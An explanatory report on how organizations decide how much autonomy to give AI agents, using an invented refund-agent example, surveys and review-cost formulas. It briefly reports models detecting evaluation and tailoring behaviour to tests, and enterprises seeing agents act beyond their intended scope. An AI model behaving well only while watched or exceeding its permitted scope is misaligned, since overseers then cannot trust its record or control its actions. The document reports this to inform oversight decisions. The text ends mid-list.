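# How organizations decide an AI agent is trustworthy enough for autonomy

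## What trust, trustworthiness and autonomy mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools that change things in the world. For example, an agent can cancel an order rather than describe how to do it, as a chatbot would. Organizations that use agents have to decide which actions an agent may take before a person reviews them. Most rely on informal evidence, such as a trial period or the seller's reputation, and few use the formal safety arguments and certificates that are routine in aviation.

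An invented retailer uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and drafts a refund, which a clerk approves or rejects. Each check takes about a minute and costs 50 cents, so checking every draft costs $5,000 a month and is roughly one full-time job. Most of the agent's mistakes are ordinary errors, such as a refund that leaves out the postage, and the retailer fixes those the next day. A few are serious failures, meaning actions whose harm is costly or hard to reverse. Here, these are refunds paid to fraudsters or for goods that nobody sent back, and the average loss is $1,000. After some months the clerk rejects very few drafts, and the retailer asks whether the clerk can stop checking them.

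The retailer doesn't know how often the agent's drafts contain a serious failure, or what share of those drafts the clerk catches. A long run of approvals could mean that the agent hardly ever fails or that the clerk has stopped reading the drafts.

In this example, the retailer is the deployer, the organization that puts the agent to work. The vendor is the company that sold the retailer the agent or its underlying model. The vendor knows how the agent was built, while the deployer chooses what the agent may do and pays for at least some of what goes wrong. One vendor, OpenAI, wrote *A practical guide to building agents* for teams making their first agents. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI advises these teams to have agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person in the early stages.

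### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is the range of actions an agent may take without a person approving them first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it similarly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and from the tools it can use. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each step. An agent that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it works through thousands of sums unsupervised, even though it can do little else.

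Their scale has five levels, named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The clerk takes the disputed claims, the agent takes the simple ones |
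| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for knowledge or preferences | The agent runs the claim and asks how lenient to be with a long-standing customer |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent does everything up to payment, then waits for the clerk |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch | The agent pays, and the clerk can only watch |

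Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. It adopts the five levels above to rate agents that organizations build for their own use.

The retailer's current arrangement is level 4, since the agent does all the work and stops only for consent to pay. If the retailer asked the clerk to approve only refunds above $200, the arrangement would still be level 4, but the agent might pay thousands of refunds a month that no person has seen. The level is too coarse a measure for the retailer's decision, so the retailer should look at the list of actions that need approval.

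One agent can also be at several levels on that list at once. The refund agent might look up orders and pay small refunds at level 5, wait for approval on large refunds at level 4, and leave suspected fraud to a clerk who uses it as a search tool, which is level 1. Products on the market vary in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4 and needs the user's approval at sensitive steps such as checkout.

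A deployer doesn't fully control its agent's level of autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as emerging from the model's behavior, the product's design and the way users supervise the agent. This partly conflicts with the idea of autonomy as a design decision, but the refund clerk example shows why both descriptions are needed. If the clerk clicks "approve" without reading, an agent designed for level 4 operates close to level 5, though nobody at the retailer decided that it should. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for level 4.

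### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the deployer's willingness to rely on the agent. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, in the agent and its setting, that would justify that reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry makes the same distinction for people, treating trust as an attitude of the person who trusts and trustworthiness as a property of the person trusted. Trust usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies this to software tools, where a person may trust an assistant with one task but not the next. Deployers therefore can't answer "do we trust the refund agent?" until they specify the task. Refunding up to $50 for parcels that the carrier admits losing is one task, and refunding a $900 laptop that the customer describes as faulty is another.

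*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes an individual developer's trust in an agent from an organization's. The developer can inspect and reject what the agent produces, while the organization also has to think about governance, accountability and long-term effects. A clerk may be happy with an agent when the finance director is not, but the decision to stop reviewing its work belongs to the organization.

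People can trust an agent that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who is in fact trustworthy. A retailer that ran a careful trial and saw no serious failures may be justified in trusting an agent and still be wrong about it. Another retailer might copy a competitor's choice without checking it and happen to get an excellent agent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. The second retailer's trust rightly fails this test, because the retailer would have trusted a bad agent just as readily. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) calls a user's trust calibrated when it accurately reflects how trustworthy the technology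 is.

Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. On one influential view, trust is reliance that can be betrayed, so relying on an alarm clock doesn't count, because nobody feels betrayed when it breaks. Defining trust as willingness to rely is what the encyclopedia entry calls a risk-assessment view, and critics fault such views for erasing the difference between trust and mere reliance. The definition is still adequate for a decision about refunds, because the retailer loses the same $1,000 whether or not it feels betrayed.

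One part of the critics' objection does apply to agents. The reasons behind an agent's good behavior matter because they affect whether the behavior will last. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but it cites experiments in which models detected that they were being evaluated and others in which models tailored their behavior to the test. An agent that behaves well because it is being checked would look fine until the checks stopped.

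### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability and reliability are often used as synonyms for trustworthiness. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete at all. Reliability, in the engineering definition that *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) adopts, is the probability of working without failure for a stated period in a stated environment, and here for a stated task as well. The length of the period makes a large difference. Suppose the refund agent commits a serious failure once in 10,000 refunds, and the failures are independent. Its reliability over one refund is 99.99%. Over a month of 10,000 refunds, it is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the retailer should expect at least one serious failure in most months.

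Safety depends on how severe an agent's failures are as well as how often they happen. An agent is safe for a given use when the harm it is likely to do there is acceptable. For example, an agent that gets a retailer's postage wrong 300 times a month, with each error costing $4 to fix, costs the retailer $1,200 a month. Another agent makes only two mistakes a month, but both are serious and together they cost $2,000. The second agent is far more reliable when measured by the number of mistakes, but it does more damage.

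Trustworthiness involves all of these, as well as qualities that none of them covers. A retail banker interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) asked for "a process that performs as planned, is auditable, and has strong traceability". Auditability and traceability concern whether people can find out afterwards what happened.

Now suppose the refund agent handles every kind of claim, in several languages, and gets 90% of them right, with the mistakes scattered at random. Of its 10,000 drafts a month, 1,000 are wrong, and the clerk still has to read them all because there is no sign of which ones those are. If the mistakes all fell among the 1,200 orders paid in foreign currency, the clerk could read only those, and the cost of checking would drop from $5,000 to $600, even though the success rate would still be 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser,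 Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a capable agent may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable without supervision.

A much weaker agent can do better if it handles only one kind of claim. Suppose it issues a refund only when the carrier's records list the parcel as lost, the order cost less than $50, and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. Everything else goes to the clerk. This agent could run on a mediocre model, and the most it can lose on any one refund is $50, provided that ordinary software enforces the cap, not just an instruction to the model. Pan and colleagues found that teams with agents in real use deliberately build them this way. The teams restrict agents to read-only access, test their changes in isolated copies of the system, or give them the same permissions as the employee they serve, and they accept less capability in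 return for control. However, a year of handling lost parcels without an error is almost no evidence that the agent can handle claims about faulty laptops.

In the third case, the agent is trustworthy enough to work alone, but the retailer doesn't trust it and pays $5,000 a month for a check that finds nothing. Anthropic believes that something like this is common, and uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. That claim should be treated with care, because Anthropic sells the models and its evidence is mostly about coding: success rates on hard tasks, the number of times people had to step in, and an outside test of how long a task a model can complete half the time. These are largely measures of capability, and a model that can finish a five-hour programming task half the time may or may not be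 fit to pay refunds unwatched. A retailer with no evidence about its agent is right to keep the clerk, even if the clerk later turns out to have been unnecessary.

### Permissions, the task and the chance to undo

In the lost-parcel case, very little of the trustworthiness came from the model. One practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, who modernizes company software, said "I don't trust AI at all" and attributed trustworthiness to the human validation, risk assessment and quality gates around the model. That view is a bit too strong, since a better model does fail less, but it is more accurate than the idea that a buyer can look up an agent's trustworthiness on a data sheet.

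People in traditional computer security often treated authorization as a stand-in for trust and expected a program to behave predictably once it had its access rights. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in agent systems, argues that this assumption fails for agents, because what an agent is allowed to do can differ from what it should do, and even a well-behaved model can take unsafe actions when its goal is ambiguous and its permissions are too broad. For example, two copies of the refund agent could have the same model and error rate, but one can pay only to the original card after a 24-hour hold, while the other can pay into any bank account immediately. If a fraudster fools both, staff can still cancel the first copy's payment during the hold, but the money sent by the second is already lost.

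Tomašev and colleagues argue that how an organization delegates a task should depend on the task's reversibility, its criticality (how severe the consequences of failure are) and its verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result). They want stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo. The retailer can check a refund amount against the order in seconds but can't easily check whether a vase arrived broken, so the same agent may merit autonomy over one kind of claim and not the other. The 24-hour hold gives the retailer time to reverse an action, but it turns a serious failure into an ordinary error only if a person or another piece of software checks the queue before the hold ends.

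The setting also includes people. In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) use the example of a retailer's refund department, where no employee may decide a claim that he or she filed as a customer. A mathematical proof that the software is correct won't stop a person from breaking that rule or a device from malfunctioning, so Fettke and Reisig argue that outsiders need to keep comparing what the department does with what it is supposed to do for as long as it operates. Feng and colleagues point out that a new tool or environment can also alter how an agent interacts with its user, so a retailer that gives its agent access to gift cards has to decide again whether the agent is trustworthy enough to act on its own.

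### Where the evidence comes from

The retailer can't observe trustworthiness directly, so it has to infer it from several kinds of evidence. A pilot run is a limited trial on real or realistic work before wider use, and it lets the retailer count failures under the trial's conditions. At a human checkpoint, a person must approve, correct or reject what the agent proposes, so the clerk stops some failures and leaves a record of them. The vendor's reputation is what the retailer concludes from the vendor's name, its other customers and what it publishes about its tests. An incident history records events in which an agent caused harm or nearly did, at the retailer or elsewhere. Formal assurance covers written safety arguments, standards, certificates and audits, which set out claims about the agent or its deployer in a form that other people can check.

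Gresham College's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audit should be linked to trust only because, when auditors do it well, it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. The informal kinds of evidence have to meet the same condition. If a bad refund agent would have looked just as good in the trial, the trial gives the retailer no reason to let the agent work without the clerk.

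## How much autonomy organizations give agents today

Most organizations that run agents keep a person close to the work. The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study by Pan and colleagues of agents in real use between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in production and 6 with one in a pilot, and ran an online survey answered by 306 people who build agents. The main survey results cover only the 86 respondents who described a system that was live or in a pilot. Some of the systems served a few hundred people and others more than a million a day.

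### Agents in production in 2025

Of the surveyed systems, 68% take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. The refund agent takes about four steps before it waits for the clerk.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fix the order of the steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each step but can't change its goal. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes don't damage the live system.

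Teams mostly rely on people to evaluate agents' work. Of the surveyed systems, 74% use human evaluation, 52% use a second language model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that use a model as a judge also have people check outputs. In two of these teams, the judge rates its confidence in each output, experts review the low-confidence outputs, and the team checks a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

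Fifteen of the 20 teams have no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with known right answers. They rely on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions of the agent to different users and compare the results. One reason may be that some agents' work is hard to check. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, but the team behind the insurance agent learns about some mistakes only when an approval arrives late or money goes missing. The person who approves an agent's work is therefore often the team's main source of data on that work, so a team that drops the approval step loses the data as well as the check.

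Pan and colleagues asked how agents get into production at all if reliability is still the biggest problem, and the answer was mostly practical limits on what an agent can damage:

- **Read-only access.** One agent investigates faults in a live service and writes bug reports, but engineers make the repairs. A read-only refund agent could look up orders and never pay anyone.
- **Sandboxes.** Rule-based checks run on an agent's changes before they reach the live system.
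- **Internal users first.** Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems, against 40% for customers. An error costs less among colleagues, and someone who knows the job is usually nearby.
- **Role-based permissions.** The agent gets the same access rights as the person using it.
- **Restricted interfaces.** One team's agent can reach the live system only through a layer of functions that hides the system's details.

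Some of these limits are weaker than they sound. If a refund clerk is allowed to pay any refund, an agent with the clerk's permissions can too, and much faster. Teams also limit agents through written instructions, which work only if the model follows them.

The study is better evidence of how careful teams work than of how common their habits are. Every survey question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation, so the 74% is 23 people. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. This sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents. A team that gave its agent too much freedom and then shut it down would not be among the 86. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

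### Surveys from 2026

In August 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked 140 self-selected readers whether their organizations let agents put changes to code or systems into live use based only on automated tests, with no human review. Plumb (2026) reports the results in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. Of the respondents, 27% said their organizations already allowed it for some low-risk agents or changes, 20% were building toward it within a year, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. Another 16% had no autonomous agents, and the rest were unsure.

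Among organizations with autonomous agents, 56% allowed such changes or were building toward them, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

That is a suspiciously large change for one month. The two surveys reached different people, and more of the August group had the final say on AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July). Plumb points out that the figure also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share in August can't explain the whole drop. But the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that quickly. It seems more likely that the August respondents came from a different mix of companies. The 56% also includes plans as well as current practice, so the drop doesn't show that any company took a permission away from an agent. The August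 figures are a rough guide to what VentureBeat's readers do, but the drop is weak evidence of a trend.

Respondents had reason to be careful with automated tests. Among those whose organizations test before release, 61% had seen an agent or other language-model feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year. In an earlier wave of the survey, republished by Machine Learning Times, only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, yet two-thirds allowed releases that depend on it or were building toward them. These answers may be compatible, since an imperfect test may be good enough for a change that is easy to undo.

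Four other surveys from 2026 asked about autonomy more broadly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ran one (Salivio, 2026, *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*). Another covered IT and security managers (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The research firm Vanson Bourne ran the largest (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The consultancy EY ran the most recent with Oxford Economics (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*).

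| Reported by | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salivio, June | 1,100 developers and technology professionals | 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention |
| Zorz, October | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 70% let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier |
| Pogorelec, November | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | 54% to 59%, depending on the type of AI, say it can act without routine review or human approval |
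| EconoTimes, December | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions |

### Why the figures disagree

The 63% and the 70% are compatible because one company could be in both groups. If the retailer let its agent pay refunds below $20 without the clerk and kept the clerk for everything else, it would now allow an action that needed approval a year ago but still rarely let the agent finish a job alone. Companies report more autonomy when asked whether they allow any such action than when asked about their usual arrangement.

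Respondents also mean different things by "agent" and "autonomous". Vanson Bourne's categories include chatbots, predictive models and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and entries. A payroll script that runs every Friday without approval is not evidence about whether a language model should pay refunds. The results for chatbots and virtual agents (59%) and predictive models (56%) are also oddly close, which suggests that some managers were expressing a general feeling about AI. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expect most of their agents to be "generally autonomous" within four years, but the definition includes humans "acting as oversight", so some of those leaders may be picturing an arrangement much like the clerk's.

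Many of the organizations behind these surveys sell products or services related to the survey topics. EY advises companies on controlling AI, and its survey found that only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders sponsored by Workato, an automation company, and Amazon Web Services. In that survey, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. A sponsor can use caution about agents as a sales argument as easily as enthusiasm, and it usually has a say in the questions. These interests don't make the figures false, but a buyer should check the exact wording before quoting one.

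The answers also depend on the respondent's role. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* that the specialists who run IT systems favor supervision more than business and IT leaders do, and are less confident that their company's governance of AI works. Vanson Bourne and EY surveyed managers and leaders, while Stack Overflow surveyed many people who use the tools themselves, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

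Finally, a company's policy can differ from what its agents do. In the survey that Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The others can't be sure that their agents follow the policy. The analyst firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

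Zorz's article suggests one reason. Respondents could name two main controls on AI, and only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least common choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself were among the most common. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Illumio sells containment products, so Nandakumara has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the survey, in which 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Usage logs, such as Anthropic's data on approvals in its coding tool Claude Code, avoid some of these problems because they record what people did.

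### Time horizons and unreviewed work

Agents' abilities have grown much faster than anything in these surveys. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks these abilities by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-5, which came out while Pan and colleagues were collecting their data, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's earlier tasks.

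METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the idea that a company can leave an agent with a 27-hour horizon alone for 27 hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person. More importantly, the agent fails half the time on tasks of that difficulty.

A refund takes minutes, so an agent with a 27-hour horizon should do far better than 50% on it. It's hard to say how much better, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. But a rough estimate is possible from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon. Making a task five times shorter therefore improved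 the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1, and on the type of curve METR fits, the odds improve fourfold again with each further fivefold cut in length. Odds of 99:1 then require a task about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For a 27-hour horizon, the task lengths are as follows.

| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person | Failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 5,000 |
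| 80% | 5.4 hours | 2,000 |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 100 |
| 99.99% | 2 seconds | 1 |

The last row is only a rough extrapolation, since it extends the curve far beyond the data. An agent built for one repetitive job may also do much better than a general model does on software tasks of the same length. But the table shows that a long horizon guarantees little about a short task repeated 10,000 times. Errors in the horizon hardly change this. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the true horizon were 62 hours, the 99% length would still be only about 18 minutes.

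Work inside a company also seems harder for agents than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and come with clear instructions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. If the curve above held, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete 84% to 90% of such tasks. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because OpenAI's agents may have run on other models and OpenAI may estimate task lengths differently.

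*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam's figures imply that the tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time are only about 12 minutes long, and Google's about 9. Naam also claims that the forecasts are 33 to 41 times too high for the same models, but this is less certain because he estimates METR horizons from a general index of benchmark scores. Anthropic has released less such data, and its models may be further ahead. Still, the 12-minute estimate is more useful to a deployer than the 27-hour one because it comes from agents doing a company's ordinary work.

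Agents also do better on some kinds of tasks than others. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

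Even within one kind of task, failures aren't spread evenly. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer can't tell from an average success rate which tasks belong to which group, or how many of the failures are serious.

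## How reliable an agent must be before review can stop

An autonomy threshold is the highest rate of serious failure at which a deployer will let an agent act without review. A first estimate of it uses four quantities: the chance p that one action is a serious failure, the average cost L of such a failure, the cost c of one review, and the catch rate d, which is the share of serious failures that the reviewer stops.

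Without review, each action costs the deployer p × L on average. With review, it costs c plus the losses that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − d) × L. Review therefore pays as long as

p × d × L > c

and the deployer can stop once p falls below

c / (d × L).

The refund example has so far counted only 50 cents for the clerk's minute and $1,000 for the money lost. Checking also takes up a supervisor's time and holds up other work, a cost that *Queue & AI* (2026) includes in its review rule. A serious failure also brings bank fees, an investigation and often a second attempt by the same fraudster. Suppose the full cost is $2 for a review and $5,000 for a serious failure. If the clerk catches 60% of serious failures, the threshold is 2 / (0.6 × 5,000), which is 1 in 1,500, or about 0.067%. The narrower costs would have given 1 in 1,200. The two results are close because only the ratio of c to L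 matters, and it changed little.

If the agent fails seriously once in 1,500 refunds, its 10,000 monthly drafts contain about 6.7 serious failures. The clerk stops four of them and saves $20,000, which is also what 10,000 reviews cost. If the agent failed once in 500 refunds, the clerk would save $60,000 a month, and the reviews would still cost $20,000. If it failed once in 10,000, the clerk would save only $3,000.

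In 1986 W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for work on manufacturing quality, proposed this rule for inspecting incoming parts. A factory should inspect every part if the fraction that is defective is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspect none if it is lower. That is the formula above with a perfect inspector. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, calls the rule "logically unimpeachable" but warns that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that it saved money, though in some of them the parts never became good enough for inspection to stop.

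### What moves the threshold

Deming's answer is all-or-nothing because he treats every part alike, so if one review is worth $2, every review is. A deployer can do better by sorting the agent's actions into kinds with different costs and calculating a threshold for each.

| Case | c | d | L | Review can stop below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent as above | $2 | 60% | $5,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
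| Lost parcels, with losses capped at $50 | $2 | 60% | $50 | 1 in 15 |
| A hold on payments that lets staff recover 80% of losses | $2 | 60% | $1,000 | 1 in 300 |
| Large business accounts | $2 | 60% | $20,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| A perfect clerk | $2 | 100% | $5,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| An inattentive clerk | $2 | 30% | $5,000 | 1 in 750 |

The last row shows that the worse the clerk is, the sooner the retailer can stop checking, because dropping a poor check gives up very little. But an agent that fails once in 800 refunds costs the retailer over $60,000 a month with or without that clerk. The formula only compares reviewing with not reviewing, so the retailer should also consider a better check, a narrower job for the agent, or no agent at all.

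*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and notes that the rule leaves out factors such as queues, differences in skill between reviewers and errors that reviewers introduce. Those errors can matter a lot. If the clerk turned one good refund in 5,000 into a serious failure, each review would cost $1 more and the threshold would move from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 1,000.

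### Being wrong about the failure rate

The retailer has to estimate p, which takes thousands of checked refunds when the rate is this low. Overestimating the agent's reliability can cost more than underestimating it. If the true rate is 1 in 150, ten times the threshold, and the retailer stops reviewing, it loses an extra $180,000 a month. If the true rate is 1 in 15,000 and the retailer keeps the clerk, it wastes $18,000 a month.

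*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also finds that trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little, using a more detailed model in which the reviewer also decides how long to look. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes on average to find if it is there, ten minutes to fix, and ten hours to deal with if it gets through. Checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. A reviewer who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does can save about 12 minutes of review time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the missed errors. A reviewer who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes.

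The model also predicts that improving an agent that still needs checking won't reduce the errors that get through, because a reviewer who knows the true error rate responds by checking less. The retailer would process refunds faster but have the same amount of fraud.

Lijo tested part of this by having a language model review briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The test covered only one AI reviewer, with explicit costs in its prompt, and a human clerk may behave differently.

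### Losses that nobody can undo

The formula needs a dollar figure for L, but for some actions no figure is convincing. Suppose the refund agent gives a customer's address to a violent former partner posing as the customer. The retailer could set L at the likely legal settlement, but that would leave out most of the harm to the customer.

Lonkar advises using money estimates only where evidence supports them, and otherwise ranking failures by severity. For a deployer, this usually means keeping a list of actions that always need approval. Irreversible actions belong on the list, as Tomašev and colleagues argued. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds actions that affect someone other than the person who delegated the task, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds unfamiliar actions.

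Approval is a weak safeguard against the worst actions, however. A clerk who catches 60% of serious failures lets 40% through. The refund agent probably doesn't need to disclose addresses, and removing that ability protects the customer better than a clerk can.

### Three agents with the same average loss

Even when every loss can be given a dollar value, agents with the same average loss can differ in how their losses are spread. Suppose three refund agents each lose the retailer an average of $1 per refund, or $10,000 a month. That is below the average loss of $3.33 per refund at the threshold, so by the formula the retailer can stop reviewing all three.

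The first agent makes independent mistakes about twice a month, and each one costs $5,000. The second almost never fails, but in one month out of 1,000 it exposes every customer's bank details, which costs $10 million. The third works perfectly except in one month out of 100, when a faulty update makes it pay 200 fraudulent claims, which costs $1 million.

| Agent | Average month | Average of the worst 1% of months | Average of the worst 0.1% of months |
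|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | $10,000 | $33,000 | $41,000 |
| Rare disaster | $10,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Many failures at once | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

If losing $1 million would bankrupt the retailer, it can afford to run only the first agent without review, because the money it saves on clerks in ordinary months is no help after bankruptcy.

The last two columns show conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 99% level, this is the average loss in the worst 1% of months. The retailer could require it to stay below $100,000, in addition to requiring p below 1 in 1,500. The first agent would pass and the other two would fail. The choice of level also matters, because the second and third agents look equally bad at 99%, and only the stricter level shows that one can lose ten times as much as the other.

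Averages of test scores have the same weakness. Lonkar proves that for any weighted average, one system can beat another overall and still do worse on what matters most. For example, suppose paying the right person counts for 10% of an agent's score. An agent that always pays the wrong person but does everything else perfectly scores 90%, and beats an agent that scores 85% on every item. Lonkar proposes a separate maximum error rate for each critical kind of failure, so that success elsewhere can't offset those failures.

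Agents are more prone to the third pattern than clerks are, because one mistake in a shared model or instruction affects every refund that relies on it. The insurer Chubb warns customers that AI errors replicate across transactions and that incidents unfold faster than the response. A mistake can also spread across companies that use the same vendor. *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a single failure upstream.

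Deming's rule was not meant for this case because, as Papadakis explains, it assumes that someone monitors the process continuously and that no parts arrive from a batch made while the process was out of control. A retailer that no longer reviews every refund should therefore keep checking some. Suppose a clerk checks 50 random refunds a day, at a cost of $3,000 a month, and catches 60% of the fraudulent ones in the sample. During the bad month, when 2% of refunds are fraudulent, the clerk has about a 45% chance each day of finding at least one, and on average finds the first after about two days. If the retailer stops the agent then, it loses about $75,000 instead of $1 million.

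Nothing this simple works for the second agent, which does all its damage at once. Its risk is also hard to measure. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the events that determine CVaR are the ones people observe least often. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) offers a method for controlling CVaR with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee requires, roughly, that future cases resemble past ones, and a faulty update breaks that condition. As with the addresses, the retailer would often do better to remove the agent's access to bank details.

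### READY: choosing how much to review

So far the choice has been between reviewing every refund of a given kind and reviewing none. If an agent signals when it is unsure, the deployer can instead review only the doubtful cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a procedure for deciding how many cases to review. Its developers, most of whom work at Scale AI, tried it on clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

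1. Define success. In the study, the agent succeeds if its verdict matches the reference verdict, which is "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate".
2. Choose the cheapest review policy that meets a target. Each agent states how confident it is, and a policy is a cut-off below which a case goes to a clinician. For a target of 76% correct, the researchers used half of the 750 cases to find the cut-off that sent the fewest cases to review while the estimated success rate stayed at 81% or more.
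3. Freeze the policy, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the final results.
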